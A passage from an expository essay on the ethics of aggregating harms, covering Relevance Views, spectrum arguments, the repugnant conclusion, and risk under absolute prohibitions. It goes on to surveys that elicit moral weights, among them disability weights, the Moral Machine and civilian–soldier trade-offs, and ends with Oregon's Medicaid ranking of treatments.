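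He would therefore give up Weak Additivity and save A and C. The principle fails even for ordinary goods, since a bookend is worth more with its pair, and a football team can lose even if each of its players is better than his opposite number. But Hart accepts that we need a good explanation each time it fails. His explanation here is a rule he calls *Match by Closeness*, which pairs each claim, where possible, with the relevant opposing claim nearest to it in strength. In the combined choice, the rule pairs the lost limbs with the paraplegia. No relevant claim is left to outweigh the death, so the fingers don't count. Hart thinks this is more respectful, because we can tell a person with a losing claim that we were helping people with similar problems.

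The rule also handles Tomlin's case with the billion. We match the one mild impairment in A with one of the mild impairments in B. The ten severe impairments still outweigh the death, so we save B as before.

Matching has a drawback that Tomlin noticed in related views. When the more serious claims on each side balance, the remaining claims decide, so one mild headache could determine which of two enormous groups we save. In *Tie-breaks and Two Types of Relevance*, Hart (2022) discusses a choice between two dying people, one of whom is beside someone whose sore throat we could also cure. He thinks we should toss a coin. But if 100 people about to lose a hand replaced the person with the sore throat, he would save them and the dying person beside them, even if no number of lost hands could outweigh a death. He therefore distinguishes two types of relevance, so that a claim can be too weak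 to outweigh a death but strong enough to break a tie between two deaths. The view then needs two thresholds, and its defenders haven't agreed on where to put even a single threshold.

In Horton's example, which Hart quotes, a pair of buttons on your left saves A or B, and a pair on your right saves C or D. If you can't reach both pairs at once, it seems you should press B and then D, but with slightly longer arms you could press A and C together. Hart answers that arm length is irrelevant. If you can choose freely within each pair, you face two separate decisions and should save B and D. You face a single decision only if choosing B prevents you from choosing C, and choosing D prevents you from choosing A.

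This deals with the arms, but it makes the right choice depend on options we don't take. When the buttons are independent, we should save B and D, though we could also save A and D, or B and C. If a wiring fault removes those two other combinations, we should save A and C instead.

### Cycles and options nobody takes

Under the principle economists call the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, removing options we wouldn't have chosen from a list shouldn't change our choice. Limits on adding up can violate this principle even in simple cases. In an example from Mann, we can save one person from death, 100 people from serious injury, or a million people from headaches. Serious injuries are relevant to death and headaches are relevant to serious injuries, but headaches aren't relevant to death. If we compare the options in pairs, we should prevent the injuries rather than the death, the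 headaches rather than the injuries, and the death rather than the headaches, so whichever option we choose, we should have chosen another.

Voorhoeve's rule avoids the cycle when all three options are available. The death makes the headaches irrelevant, so we should prevent the injuries. But if we couldn't save the dying person, we should cure the headaches. The option of saving her therefore changes what we should do for the others, even though we don't take it.

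Voorhoeve replies that her presence changes the moral character of the options. Curing headaches when we could have saved her life is disrespectful to her, but there is no such disrespect when nobody is dying. Tomlin finds this convincing, and argues that even utilitarians need a similar reply. Suppose a utilitarian has one prize for Ann, Ben or Cal. Other people would be happiest if Ann got it, then Ben, then Cal. But Cal would be miserable if he lost to Ann in particular. The utilitarian should then choose Cal over Ann, Ann over Ben, and Ben over Cal. The utilitarian can avoid this cycle by treating "Ann wins and Cal loses" as a different option from "Ann wins and Ben loses", and Voorhoeve can redescribe his options in the same way. As with Broome's reply about fair chances, the redescription has to reflect a real moral difference, or we could excuse any inconsistency.

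This defence concerns whom we ought to save. The claim that one death is *worse* than any number of headaches is harder to defend if we also think that enough headaches are worse than the injuries, and that enough injuries are worse than the death. We then have to deny that "worse than" is transitive. Tomlin finds that very hard to accept, though the philosopher Larry Temkin has been willing to consider it.

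Mann accepts that Voorhoeve's reply removes the inconsistency but thinks his rule still goes wrong with three options. Suppose we can save one person from death, 1,000 people from serious injury, or both 999 people from serious injury and a million from headaches. Under the rule, the dying person's claim again makes the headaches irrelevant, so we should prevent the 1,000 injuries. But the injuries in each of the other two options outweigh her claim, so we won't save her. Mann thinks the headaches should then help us choose between those two options.

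She also shows how a disastrous option can distort the size of a claim. Suppose we can keep one person in full health and leave a million with headaches, or let the one die and cure the million. Full health is worth 100, a headache lowers it to 99, and death is 0. There is also a third option, in which everybody dies. If we measure each claim from the worst outcome available, every person we cure goes from 0 to 100, so all the claims are relevant. Curing the headaches scores 100,000,000 and saving the one person's life scores 99,000,100, so adding an option that nobody would choose leads to the conclusion that we should let her die.

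Mann's remedy is to treat a claim as a reason to choose one option *instead of* a particular alternative, never as a reason to choose it overall. The headaches then count against preventing 1,000 injuries but not against saving the life. She concedes that when there are more than two options, we can't represent such reasons as adding value to an option. So on her version of the view, a scoring function that gives each option one number can't work. She also accepts that knowing which option wins in each pair isn't enough to resolve a cycle, and proposes a further rule for choosing.

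Horton has since argued that limits on adding up give unacceptable verdicts when we face risks and make several decisions. Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, shows that the same problem arises without risk, and concludes that the limits really conflict with certain principles about choices made over time. Wu rejects those principles, partly because they also conflict with our intuitions about parity and cyclical preferences.

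### From one death to a billion headaches

Anyone who accepts that "worse than" is transitive faces a *spectrum argument*, which connects a grave harm to a trivial one through small steps. In this invented series, each row has a lesser harm than the row above it but ten times as many victims:

| People | Harm to each |
|---|---|
| 1 | Death |
| 10 | Paraplegia |
| 100 | Loss of a leg |
| 1,000 | Loss of a hand |
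| 10,000 | Loss of a finger |
| 100,000 | Broken arm |
| 1 million | A week of migraine |
| 10 million | A day of migraine |
| 100 million | A bad headache for an afternoon |
| 1 billion | A mild headache for an hour |

Each row is plausibly worse than the one above. If so, and if "worse than" is transitive, a billion mild headaches are worse than one death. Someone who thinks a particular step is too large can multiply the victims by a thousand instead of ten, or insert more harms in between.

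To avoid the conclusion without giving up transitivity, we have to reject at least one step, however many victims it adds. Suppose we reject the step from broken arms to migraines. If we can rank everything, 100,000 broken arms are then at least as bad as any number of week-long migraines. That may seem tolerable, but if we divide the step into a hundred smaller ones, we still have to reject one of them. Then no number of people suffering one harm could be worse than a fixed number suffering a harm that is only slightly more severe. Mann considers a version of the Relevance View (Tomlin's name for theories like Voorhoeve's) with a boundary like this, but doubts that it would still count as a Relevance View.

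### The repugnant conclusion

In 1984 Parfit described the same pattern in comparisons of populations. Suppose there are 10 billion people, each with an excellent life at a well-being level of 100. It would seem better to have twice as many people whose lives were only 10% less good. If we repeat this step 44 times, we get about 1.8 × 10²³ people at a level just below 1, where lives are barely worth living. If every step is an improvement and "better than" is transitive, this enormous population is better than the original one. Parfit called this the *repugnant conclusion*.

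A plain sum of well-being implies this conclusion directly. The original population has a total of one trillion, so more than a trillion people at level 1 have a higher total. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't imply it, since the theorem covers only a fixed population. Someone could accept his sum for the people who exist and rank populations of different sizes by average well-being. But then adding happy people makes things worse if they are slightly less happy than everyone else. And if everyone is in agony, adding people in slightly milder agony makes things better.

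Limits based on claims don't apply directly to choices between populations. Voorhoeve gives a claim to each person whose well-being is at stake, and it isn't clear that someone who will never exist has a claim. Mann's rule for choosing between populations uses relevance to limit how far we may add up possible people's well-being.

### How parity could break the chain

Someone who believes that options can be on a par can reject a step in the table without saying that the broken arms are at least as bad as the migraines. Perhaps neither group of harms is worse, and they aren't equally bad either. The chain then breaks, because each row must be worse than the one before.

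An ordinary gap isn't enough to stop the sequence from reaching the headaches. Suppose one broken arm is as bad as anywhere from 3 to 30 weeks of migraine, and no figure in that range is the correct one. A million week-long migraines are worse than 100,000 broken arms if the rate is 3 weeks per arm, but less bad if it is 30, so neither group is worse. But more than 3 million migraines are worse at every allowed rate. We can put a number above 3 million in the table, enlarge the later rows to match, and still reach the headaches, though with a larger final number.

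So the gap has to persist however many migraines we add. The range of exchange rates must either have no upper limit or include the possibility that broken arms have lexical priority over migraines. This is a much stronger claim than the one about the lawyer and the clarinettist. In that kind of case, and in the earlier model with weights from 0.4 to 0.6, a large enough improvement to one option makes it better than the other.

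A similar reply is that "worse" is vague. There may be several acceptable ways to make it precise, each with its own cut-off. On one of them, no number of migraines is worse than a broken arm. On another, no number of broken arms is worse than a lost finger. Every version has a cut-off somewhere between death and a mild headache, so one death is definitely worse than any number of mild headaches. Yet we can't definitely reject any particular step, which explains why we can't find the faulty one. But each precise version still implies that, for some pair of similar harms, no number of the lesser harm is worse than one instance of the greater.

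### Prohibitions and risk

Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised a different problem for absolute prohibitions, which is that we are seldom certain whether an act will violate one. Michael Huemer also raised this problem for lexical priority. Suppose the council accepts an absolute prohibition on killing innocent people and wants to demolish two derelict buildings. It has searched both, but for each building there is still a 4% chance that someone is hiding inside and will die in the demolition.

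If any chance of killing someone rules out an act, the council can't demolish either building or run a bus service. Lexical priority has nearly the same effect if the council must first minimise the chance of killing. It would have to prefer a one-in-two-billion chance to a one-in-a-billion chance, however many jobs or homes that choice lost. Two options rarely carry exactly the same risk, so the rest of the score would rarely matter.

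The council could apply the prohibition only when the chance of killing someone is above 5%. Each demolition would then be allowed, because its risk is 4%. But if the risks are independent, demolishing both buildings carries a 7.84% chance of killing someone (1 − 0.96 × 0.96), which is above the limit. So the council may demolish either building, but may not order both demolitions in one vote. It could also get around the limit by splitting a forbidden job with a 5.91% risk into two independent stages, each with a permitted risk of 3%.

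A natural reply is to evaluate the acts jointly. The council is considering a plan to demolish both buildings, so it should judge the risk of the whole plan. It may then demolish either building but not both. This is not strange, since a person with £10 may likewise be free to buy lunch or a book but not both.

But this reply requires us to say which acts belong together. Suppose every car journey has a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone. A person who makes three journeys a day passes the 5% limit after about 47 years, so judging a lifetime of driving as one act could forbid it. If 10,000 residents each make three journeys a day and we judge their driving together, the town passes the limit on the second day. Judging enough acts together brings back the result that almost nothing is allowed.

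Once the first building is down and nobody has been hurt, only the second 4% risk remains. That may justify going ahead if the council only then thought of the second demolition. But if the council planned both from the start, it knew then that it was taking a combined risk of 7.84%, and has to justify that risk instead.

A finite penalty avoids the difficulty. If a killing subtracts 1,000 points, a 4% chance of one subtracts 40, and two such chances subtract 80. As long as the benefits of the two demolitions don't depend on each other, the council can judge them separately or together and get the same answer. But enough small benefits can outweigh the penalty, as they could with the broken promise. If the council limits which benefits may count against a killing, it also has to deal with Tomlin's and Horton's cases.

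### The price of always adding

Someone who always adds up claims has none of these problems in choosing whom to save. Adding a claim to a group always raises its total, equal claims get equal weight, two groups that win separately also win together, and totals can't form a cycle. But she has to accept that enough headaches outweigh a life. *Relevance and Non-Consequentialist Aggregation* (Kelleher 2014) notes the implication that we could be permitted to let one person die to cure some number of mild headaches. At the council's figures, just over 12,500 headaches would be enough.

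Always helping the person with the strongest claim is also consistent, but Tomlin finds it even less plausible, since it could mean saving one life instead of sparing a billion people from paralysis. He says he was ready to accept limits on adding up until he found his own counterexamples. He now thinks we must either always add or find a better kind of limit.

Some supporters of adding distrust our intuitions about huge numbers, but the spectrum argument relies on those intuitions too. We can't imagine 100 million bad headaches any better than a billion mild ones, so our confidence about which is worse may be just as unreliable.

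Both sides face some of these problems. Anyone who rejects the repugnant conclusion has to reject a step in Parfit's series or give up transitivity, even if she is willing to add up headaches in a fixed population. Someone who always adds in rescue cases can still accept a prohibition on killing, and then she has to explain what to do about the two buildings. Defenders of either kind of limit have to say which decisions we should judge together, since their verdicts about Horton's buttons, the hospital's budget and the demolitions all depend on that choice.

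A proof could settle part of the dispute. Tomlin fears, but has not proved, that no rule with limits can satisfy both Equal Consideration and the Principle of Addition. If someone proved it, defenders of limits would know which principle they had to give up. If someone found a rule that satisfied both and still counted paraplegia but not headaches against a death, Tomlin's main objection would fail. Hart has already shown that limits unavoidably conflict with Weak Additivity. The remaining question is whether that principle is a requirement or, as he thinks, a default that we can set aside for good reason. Proof can't settle whether to accept each step of a spectrum argument. The best evidence against a step would be that people reject it when they consider it alone, before they know where the series leads.

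## Whether surveys and experiments can supply the weights

Most of the rules considered so far need someone to judge how much one harm matters compared with another. The council used its own members' weights, but it could have surveyed the whole town or borrowed figures from researchers who have put similar questions to tens of thousands of people. Both approaches work only if people's trade-offs are fairly stable and researchers can ask about them without changing the answers.

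### Four ways to ask

Health researchers have long used surveys to set weights. They express how bad a condition is as a *disability weight*, from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. Suppose we want the weight for severe back pain that never goes away.

A *standard gamble* is von Neumann's lottery method applied to health. We ask a woman with back pain to imagine an operation that will either cure her or kill her, and to name the highest risk of death she would accept. If she says 5%, her back pain has a weight of 0.05, on a scale where death has a weight of 1.

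A *time trade-off* removes the risk. We ask her to compare 20 years with back pain to a shorter life in full health. If 16 healthy years seem just as good to her, she would give up a fifth of her remaining life, so the weight is 0.2.

In a *person trade-off*, a respondent compares two programmes that help other people. One would prevent 100 deaths, and the other would spare some number of similar people a lifetime of back pain. If she thinks the programmes are equally good when the second helps 1,000 people, each case of back pain counts as a tenth of a death, so its weight is 0.1.

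In a *paired comparison*, researchers ask only which of two people is healthier, then estimate how far apart the conditions are from how often respondents disagree. Suppose 69% say that someone with partial hearing loss is healthier than someone with back pain, and 84% say that someone with back pain is healthier than someone with severe depression. The usual model assumes that each judgment includes a random error that follows a bell curve, so people disagree more often when two conditions are close. On that curve, 69% corresponds to a gap of half a unit and 84% to a gap of one unit, so the second gap is twice the first. This gives an interval scale, so researchers need another question to place full health at 0 and death at 1.

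One person could honestly give all three of the first answers. If she dreads gambling with her life, her standard gamble will give a low weight, and if she cares little about distant years, her time trade-off will give a high one. Her person trade-off also depends on what she thinks is fair between people. These differences matter because one death is as bad as 20 cases of back pain at a weight of 0.05, but only five at 0.2.

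The person trade-off is closest to the council's problem, but it assumes that the respondent is willing to add up harms to different people. Taurek would refuse to answer, and someone who agrees with Voorhoeve could say that no number of headaches is as bad as 100 deaths. Paired comparisons avoid this difficulty, but if nearly everyone agrees that two hours of headache are worse than one, the model will overstate a small difference in harm as a large one.

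### Agreement about health

The Global Burden of Disease project estimates how much health people lose to each disease and injury. Experts set its first disability weights by deliberation. *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury* (Salomon, Vos and colleagues, 2012) replaced these with weights from public surveys. According to *Burden of Depressive Disorders by Country, Sex, Age, and Year*, 14,710 people took part in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and another 16,328 answered online. Respondents compared random pairs drawn from 220 short descriptions of health states. To anchor the scale, the researchers added a kind of person trade-off, which asked about the overall health benefits of programmes that save lives or prevent disease.

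Each survey's results correlated at 0.9 or higher with the pooled results, except in Bangladesh, where the correlation was 0.75. Salomon and colleagues concluded that such judgments vary much less between cultures than many people had thought. *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people* describes a repeat of the exercise in Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden. The project's 2021 edition drew on both sets of surveys. *The global epidemiology and health burden of the autism spectrum* reports applying the same weights regardless of age, sex or country.

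Two sets of weights can be highly correlated and still imply very different exchange rates. If one country's weights were exactly double another's, the correlation would be perfect. *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?* found a high correlation between the project's weights and those from 37,318 Japanese respondents, but 55 of the 226 comparable health states differed by more than a factor of two. If a condition has a weight of 0.02 in one survey and 0.04 in another, 50 cases equal one death in the first survey, compared with 25 in the second. A health service could fund different programmes depending on which survey it used.

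The agreement is also mostly about who is healthier, which isn't the same as whom we should help. Two people can agree that blindness is a greater loss of health than a bad knee, but disagree about whether to prevent one case of blindness or cure 50 bad knees. These surveys also don't compare health with jobs or promises, so the council could use them for only part of its score.

### Trading civilians for soldiers

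In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (2022), Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues asked people what was morally right when two values conflict. In their story, country A is certain to win a war against country B, and can end it sooner by bombing B's civilians. In one scenario, 6 million soldiers will die if A bombs nobody, and every million civilians killed saves 2 million soldiers, up to 3 million civilians. Respondents could choose either extreme or, in most scenarios, something in between.

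Each of the 1,745 respondents judged 21 scenarios with different numbers, in which the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts. They also judged all 21 with one fact changed, so that either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered. In at least one version, 71% of respondents chose an intermediate option at least once, so many people don't treat killing civilians as absolutely forbidden.

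The researchers then checked whether each person's answers could all come from one ranking. Suppose someone facing the scenario above sacrifices all 3 million civilians to save all 6 million soldiers. She could have spared 2 million civilians and saved 2 million soldiers instead, so she must prefer saving 6 million soldiers to sparing only 2 million civilians. Another scenario puts 2 million civilians and 7 million soldiers at risk. If she spares all the civilians and lets all the soldiers die, she ranks sparing 2 million civilians above saving 7 million soldiers. The two answers contradict each other, provided she thinks that saving more people is better. Economists call the general rule against such contradictions the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference.

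In the basic version, 71% of respondents never broke the rule, compared with 77% and 78% in the other two versions. Simulated respondents who answered at random broke it a median of 61 times. The 367 people who gave the same extreme answer every time couldn't contradict themselves. But among those who chose intermediate options in the basic version, 59% also had no contradictions.

Guzmán and colleagues also fitted a formula to the average answers. If we round one of its parameters to 2, the formula is:

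v = √(αc) + √((1 − α)s)

Here c and s are the numbers of civilians and soldiers who survive, and α is the weight on civilians. In the basic version α was 0.61. It fell to 0.49 when the civilians had supported the war and rose to 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered. When equal numbers of each survive, one more civilian is therefore worth about 1.25 soldiers in the basic version, 1 soldier if the civilians supported the war, and 2 if the soldiers volunteered. If four times as many soldiers as civilians survive, each rate doubles.

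So the average respondent traded off civilians against soldiers in an orderly way, but not at a fixed rate. The rate depended on how many of each would survive and on whether they had consented to the risk. A council that wanted to use such a weight would need to know which circumstances it came from.

The psychologist Joshua Greene theorizes that an emotional alarm makes harming bystanders feel forbidden, while slower reasoning adds up lives. He replied that this theory doesn't rule out compromises. Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023), in *Reply to Greene*, answered that it can't explain compromises this consistent. Whoever is right, the respondents gave consistent answers to similar questions that stated the numbers. *The Influence of Spatial Distance and Trade-Off Salience on Ethical Decision-Making* (2025) points out that real moral choices rarely come with such clear death tolls,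 and that people who see a choice as a moral one tend to avoid making trade-offs at all.

### How the question changes the answer

A swing weight has to grow with the range it covers, as the weight on deaths did when the factory threatened 20 lives instead of 2. In *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993) found that people adjust their weights too little. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, gives their average result as 0.34 on an index where 1 means full adjustment and 0 means none.

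Scores on the index depend on how people are asked for their weights. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) compared three methods. Monat reports that direct ratings of importance scored 0.12, swing weights 0.62, and questions about explicit trade-offs between 0.63 and 0.78. The council's workshop therefore used one of the better methods, but even that one may leave a serious error in the weights.

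Monat shows this with a car buyer who gives price a weight of 70% and fuel economy, performance and style 10% each. The three cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100, and the most expensive is the best on every other criterion. The best car on each criterion scores 10 and the worst scores 0.

| Weight on price | Cheapest car | Dearest car |
|---|---|---|
| 70% (no adjustment for the small range) | 7.0 | 3.0 |
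| 51% (partial adjustment) | 5.1 | 4.9 |
| 18% (full adjustment) | 1.8 | 8.2 |

The partial adjustment is about what Fischer found for swing weights, and the buyer still ends up with the worst car to save $200.

Monat thinks people resist adjusting their weights because they see importance as fixed. He would let them keep their weights and change the scales instead, so that 0 and 10 stand for the worst and best levels they can imagine, whatever is on the list. That would help the car buyer, who has a good idea of what cars cost, more than it would help the council. Two councillors could give "deaths" the same weight and mean very different things by it if the worst case one can imagine is 10 deaths and the worst the other can imagine is 10,000.

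Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt reported in 1988 that people also give a criterion more weight when it is listed as two items. Suppose the facilitator of the factory workshop had divided "jobs lost" into "lost income" and "strain on families", and the council had given each part 50 points. Jobs would have counted for 100 points instead of 70, and keeping the factory open would have beaten closing it by 130 to 120. One remedy is to ask for the weights again with the list divided differently, and to treat a criterion's weight as unsettled if its total changes.

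### Refusing to trade

Some people won't answer the question. In experiments published in 2000, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues had participants read about a hospital administrator who could spend a million dollars either on saving a dying boy or on the hospital's other needs. Participants thought worse of him if he took a long time to decide, even when he chose to save the boy. Tetlock calls this choice a *taboo trade-off*, because it sets a sacred value such as life against an ordinary one such as money. When the administrator instead had to choose between two dying children, which Tetlock calls a *tragic trade-off*, participants thought better of him for taking his time.

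It is hard to get a monetary weight for life from a survey, because a refusal to name a sum can mean several things. A respondent who says that no sum is enough may believe that life and money have no exchange rate, as Raz thought of companionship and money. She may also be showing what kind of person she is, or objecting to the question. Researchers who value public goods often discard such replies as protests, so their results reflect only the people who were willing to trade.

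The refusals may also depend on how the choice is described. The hospital's other needs presumably included other patients, so the administrator was also choosing between lives, though the choice wasn't described that way. Guzmán's respondents, who could see lives on both sides, mostly did trade. A refusal to exchange a life for a million dollars is weak evidence that the values have no common measure if people accept the exchange once they know what the money would buy, and stronger evidence if they still refuse.

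### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine is a website that asked visitors what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Each scenario showed two groups of one to five characters, and the visitor chose which group would die. The scenarios varied nine things:

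- whether the characters were humans or pets
- how many there were
- their age, sex, fitness and social status
- whether they were passengers or pedestrians
- whether the pedestrians were crossing legally
- whether the car had to swerve to spare them

Visitors judged 13 scenarios at a time, nearly all drawn from about 26 million possibilities. Because the features varied randomly, the researchers could estimate how much each one affected the choice, averaged over all the others. Economists and market researchers use the same technique, *conjoint analysis*, to learn which product features matter to buyers.

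Respondents most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of sparing young characters was 0.49 higher than the probability of sparing old ones. If every choice had been between young and old, respondents would have spared the young about three times in four.

That 0.49 isn't a weight. We would get about the same figure if everybody spared the young three times in four, or if three quarters of people always spared the young and the rest always spared the old. The figure also doesn't measure how many old people count as much as one child, which a scoring function needs.

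Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries into three clusters by their preferences. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in a cluster that includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in one made up largely of Latin American countries. People in countries with more economic inequality also treated rich and poor characters less equally. The visitors chose to take part, so they may not be typical of their countries, and the scenarios left no doubt about who would die.

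In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) objected that visitors who thought sex or status should make no difference had no way to say so. They asked people in the United States and Britain how to program self-driving cars. When respondents had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% chose women. When another group could also choose to treat men and women equally, 97.9% did. The weight on sex would be large if derived from the first question but close to zero if derived from the second.

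In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues pointed out that the first two options mentioned killing and the third didn't, though it could equally have said that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". When Bigman and Gray used less attractive wording in a second study, the share choosing equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions. Awad and colleagues also had data from 585,531 visitors who had set sliders to show how much each feature should matter, with equal treatment in the middle. The middle was the most common setting for sex, fitness and status, but not for age. Each slider started from an estimate based on the visitor's earlier choices, which may have influenced where people left it, but those who moved a slider showed the same pattern.

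A small recent study adds to the doubt about age. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argued that "treat them equally" doesn't tell a car what to do. They offered 102 people specific rules that ignore personal features: stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim. Averaged over these rules, respondents chose to ignore sex 90% of the time, status 74%, and age only 41%. In Bigman and Gray's two studies, the figures for age were 77% and 61%.

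Across the studies, people fairly consistently give sex little or no weight when they have that option. The results for age differ, and the studies' wording and samples vary too much to tell which figure is closest to what people think.

### Sums and bargains

*Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) tested the rule for combining gains, not the weights. It compared adding the groups' gains with multiplying them. The result of multiplying them is called the *Nash product* and comes from the mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining. In one example, three groups of equal size pay for medical visits. One proposal saves the first group $1 a visit and the other two $101 each, while another saves every group $51.

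| Savings per visit | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|
| $1, $101, $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| $51, $51, $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The researchers showed American adults many scenarios in which the two rules disagreed and asked which of three proposals was the best compromise. They collected 216 responses in each of four conditions, which differed in the charts shown with the numbers. Depending on the condition, 116 to 165 responses matched the product and 24 to 38 matched the sum.

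Utilitarians have two replies to this result, which seems to count against their view. First, multiplying the gains ranks proposals exactly as adding their logarithms does, so the rule is still additive, but each extra unit of gain counts for less. A utilitarian can agree that saving $101 isn't twice as good for someone as saving $51. This reply is weaker for the scenarios in which the gains were extra years of life. Second, the word "compromise" may have encouraged people to choose even splits that they might not have called the *best* outcome.

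The product also depends on the starting point from which we measure savings. Suppose another scheme is about to save every group $100 a visit, and we include those savings in the totals. The products become 101 × 201 × 201, or 4,080,501, for the uneven proposal and 151³, or 3,442,951, for the even one. This reverses the ranking by product but not the ranking by sum. Anyone who prefers the bargaining rule therefore has to say what people are entitled to before the bargaining starts.

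### Whether errors in the weights matter

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes gave a reason to think that weights need not be exact. He studied formulas that predict outcomes, such as students' later grades, from several measurements. Statisticians normally choose the weights that best fit past cases. Dawes instead put the measurements on a common scale and weighted them equally, and the predictions were almost as good. On new cases they were sometimes better, because weights fitted to a small sample also reflect chance patterns in that sample.

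Equal weights work well when the criteria tend to go together. If students with high test scores usually have good references too, most ways of combining the two will pick out the same students. We can see how much this matters by comparing two scores, one with equal weights and one that weights the first criterion three times as heavily as the second. The correlation between the two scores depends on how the criteria themselves are correlated:

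| Correlation between the criteria | Correlation between the two scores |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.96 |
| 0 | 0.89 |
| −0.5 | 0.76 |
| −0.8 | 0.55 |

The weights matter much more when the criteria conflict, as they do in most hard moral choices. If one option is at least as good as another on every criterion and better on one, the council can drop the worse option without any weights. The remaining options form the *Pareto set*, in which any option that is better than another on one criterion is worse on some other. With two criteria, the best of these options on the first is always the worst on the second. Equal weights can't decide the factory case, because each option is better on two of the four criteria.

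Dawes could also check his predictions against the grades students eventually got, and count how often each formula was right. But if the council gives deaths the wrong weight, it can't discover the mistake from later results.

Monat worries about errors in weights but accepts that these errors often don't change the choice. They are serious when the options differ little on a heavily weighted criterion, as with the prices of the cars. Different ways of asking produce different weights, and the council can look for such cases with a sensitivity analysis that covers the whole range.

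### What people would trade and what they should

Even a perfect survey would measure only what people think. If the residents of a town consistently counted a foreigner's life as half a resident's, every method could give the same weight of 0.5, and the council would still need a moral argument for using it. Similarly, Bigman and Gray argue that if the Moral Machine had forced visitors to choose between black and white characters, the averages might have shown a racial bias, but that wouldn't mean people wanted racist cars.

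People don't always endorse their own trade-offs. Visitors to the Moral Machine tended to spare characters of high status, yet on the sliders they most often asked for equal treatment. Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* describes earlier studies of nearly 2,000 people, who said that a car should value its occupants and pedestrians equally, but that they would rather buy one that put the occupants first. In both cases the respondents' answers conflict, so we can question one of them without relying on any philosopher's theory.

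Researchers could use such conflicts to find out which weights people stand by. They could show a councillor that her weight on jobs rose from 70 to 100 when the list split jobs into two items, and ask which figure she accepts now. They could give the same people a standard gamble, a time trade-off and a person trade-off, show them where their answers disagree, and ask for reasons. The council would have more reason to use weights that people kept after this, and could defend to those who would lose by them, than to use first answers to a questionnaire.

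It would also help to ask people who know what the harms are like. Patients often rate their own condition as less bad than the general public does. Some of the difference may come from the public not knowing what living with an illness is like, and some from patients lowering their expectations. If healthy people changed their answers after spending time with patients, that would suggest they had lacked knowledge. But if patients who recovered said they had forgotten how much they were missing, the public's first answers might have been closer to the truth.

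## What happened when public bodies scored goods and harms

In 1990 Oregon applied survey weights to a real budget. It wanted to offer Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to more residents and pay for this by covering fewer treatments. Other public bodies use scores to decide which medicines to buy, who gets a donated lung and how strictly to limit air pollution. Because these bodies published their methods, we can work out what the weights implied and see what happened when people objected.

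### Oregon's list of treatments

Oregon's legislature set up a Health Services Commission of eleven people, five of them doctors, to rank treatments from most to least important. The commission's first formula divided the cost of each treatment by its expected benefit, which was the improvement in a patient's health multiplied by the number of years it would last. Treatments with the lowest cost per unit of benefit ranked highest.

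*A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon*, by DiPrete and Coffman, explains where the figures came from. The commission asked 1,001 Oregonians in a survey how much a problem such as shortness of breath or hearing loss affects a person's health. It also held twelve public hearings and about 50 focus groups. Few treatments had good studies of their outcomes, so specialists estimated most of the results from experience.

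Every commissioner disagreed with the first list. It ranked cheap, effective treatments for minor problems, such as crooked teeth caused by thumb-sucking, above moderately expensive, moderately effective treatments for very serious conditions.

In an invented example, a dental treatment costs $50 and improves a child's health by 0.05 for ten years, on a scale from 0 for death to 1 for full health. That is 0.5 units of benefit, at $100 a unit. An operation costs $6,000 and gives a dying patient 40 years in full health, which is 40 units at $150 a unit. The dental treatment ranks higher because it costs less per unit.

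The figures Oregon actually used were poor. Tengs, Meyer and colleagues compared the state's lists with cost-effectiveness estimates from published research in *Oregon's medicaid ranking and cost-effectiveness*. If the commission had applied its formula to accurate figures for the 1990 list, the two rankings should have been similar, but their correlation was −0.08. The correlation was 0.39 for one of the later lists, even though the commission had stopped using the formula by then.

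Better data wouldn't have prevented the dental result, which follows even if the invented figures are exact. The formula was also wrong for the commission's purpose. Hadorn explains that dividing cost by benefit is meant to show how to get the most health from a fixed budget. With $6,000, the state could pay for one operation and gain 40 units, or treat 120 children's teeth and gain 60. But the commission wanted to know which treatments mattered most, and cost per unit doesn't measure that.

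Ranking treatments by benefit alone would put the operation ahead of the dental treatment, by 40 to 0.5. But the state would still have to choose between one operation and 120 dental treatments, and if it added up the benefits, it would choose the dental treatments. Someone who accepts Voorhoeve's limits would say that adding up the benefits is the mistake. A utilitarian could say that 0.05 is too high a figure for crooked teeth, since the operation would do more good than the 120 dental treatments if the figure were below about 0.033. Oregon's experience doesn't settle which objection is right, because the commissioners were reacting to both bad data and an unsuitable formula.

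The commissioners dropped the formula and sorted treatments into 17 ranked categories. Treatments that prevent death and lead to full recovery came first, followed by maternity care. Effectiveness and cost affected the order only within a category, so this was a form of lexical priority. The commissioners then moved some treatments by hand. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that the new list had 709 procedures, with treatment for bacterial pneumonia first and treatment for babies born without brains last. It also reported doubts about whether it was moral to ration care by formula, and whether money that mostly went to poor mothers and children should be spread more thinly.

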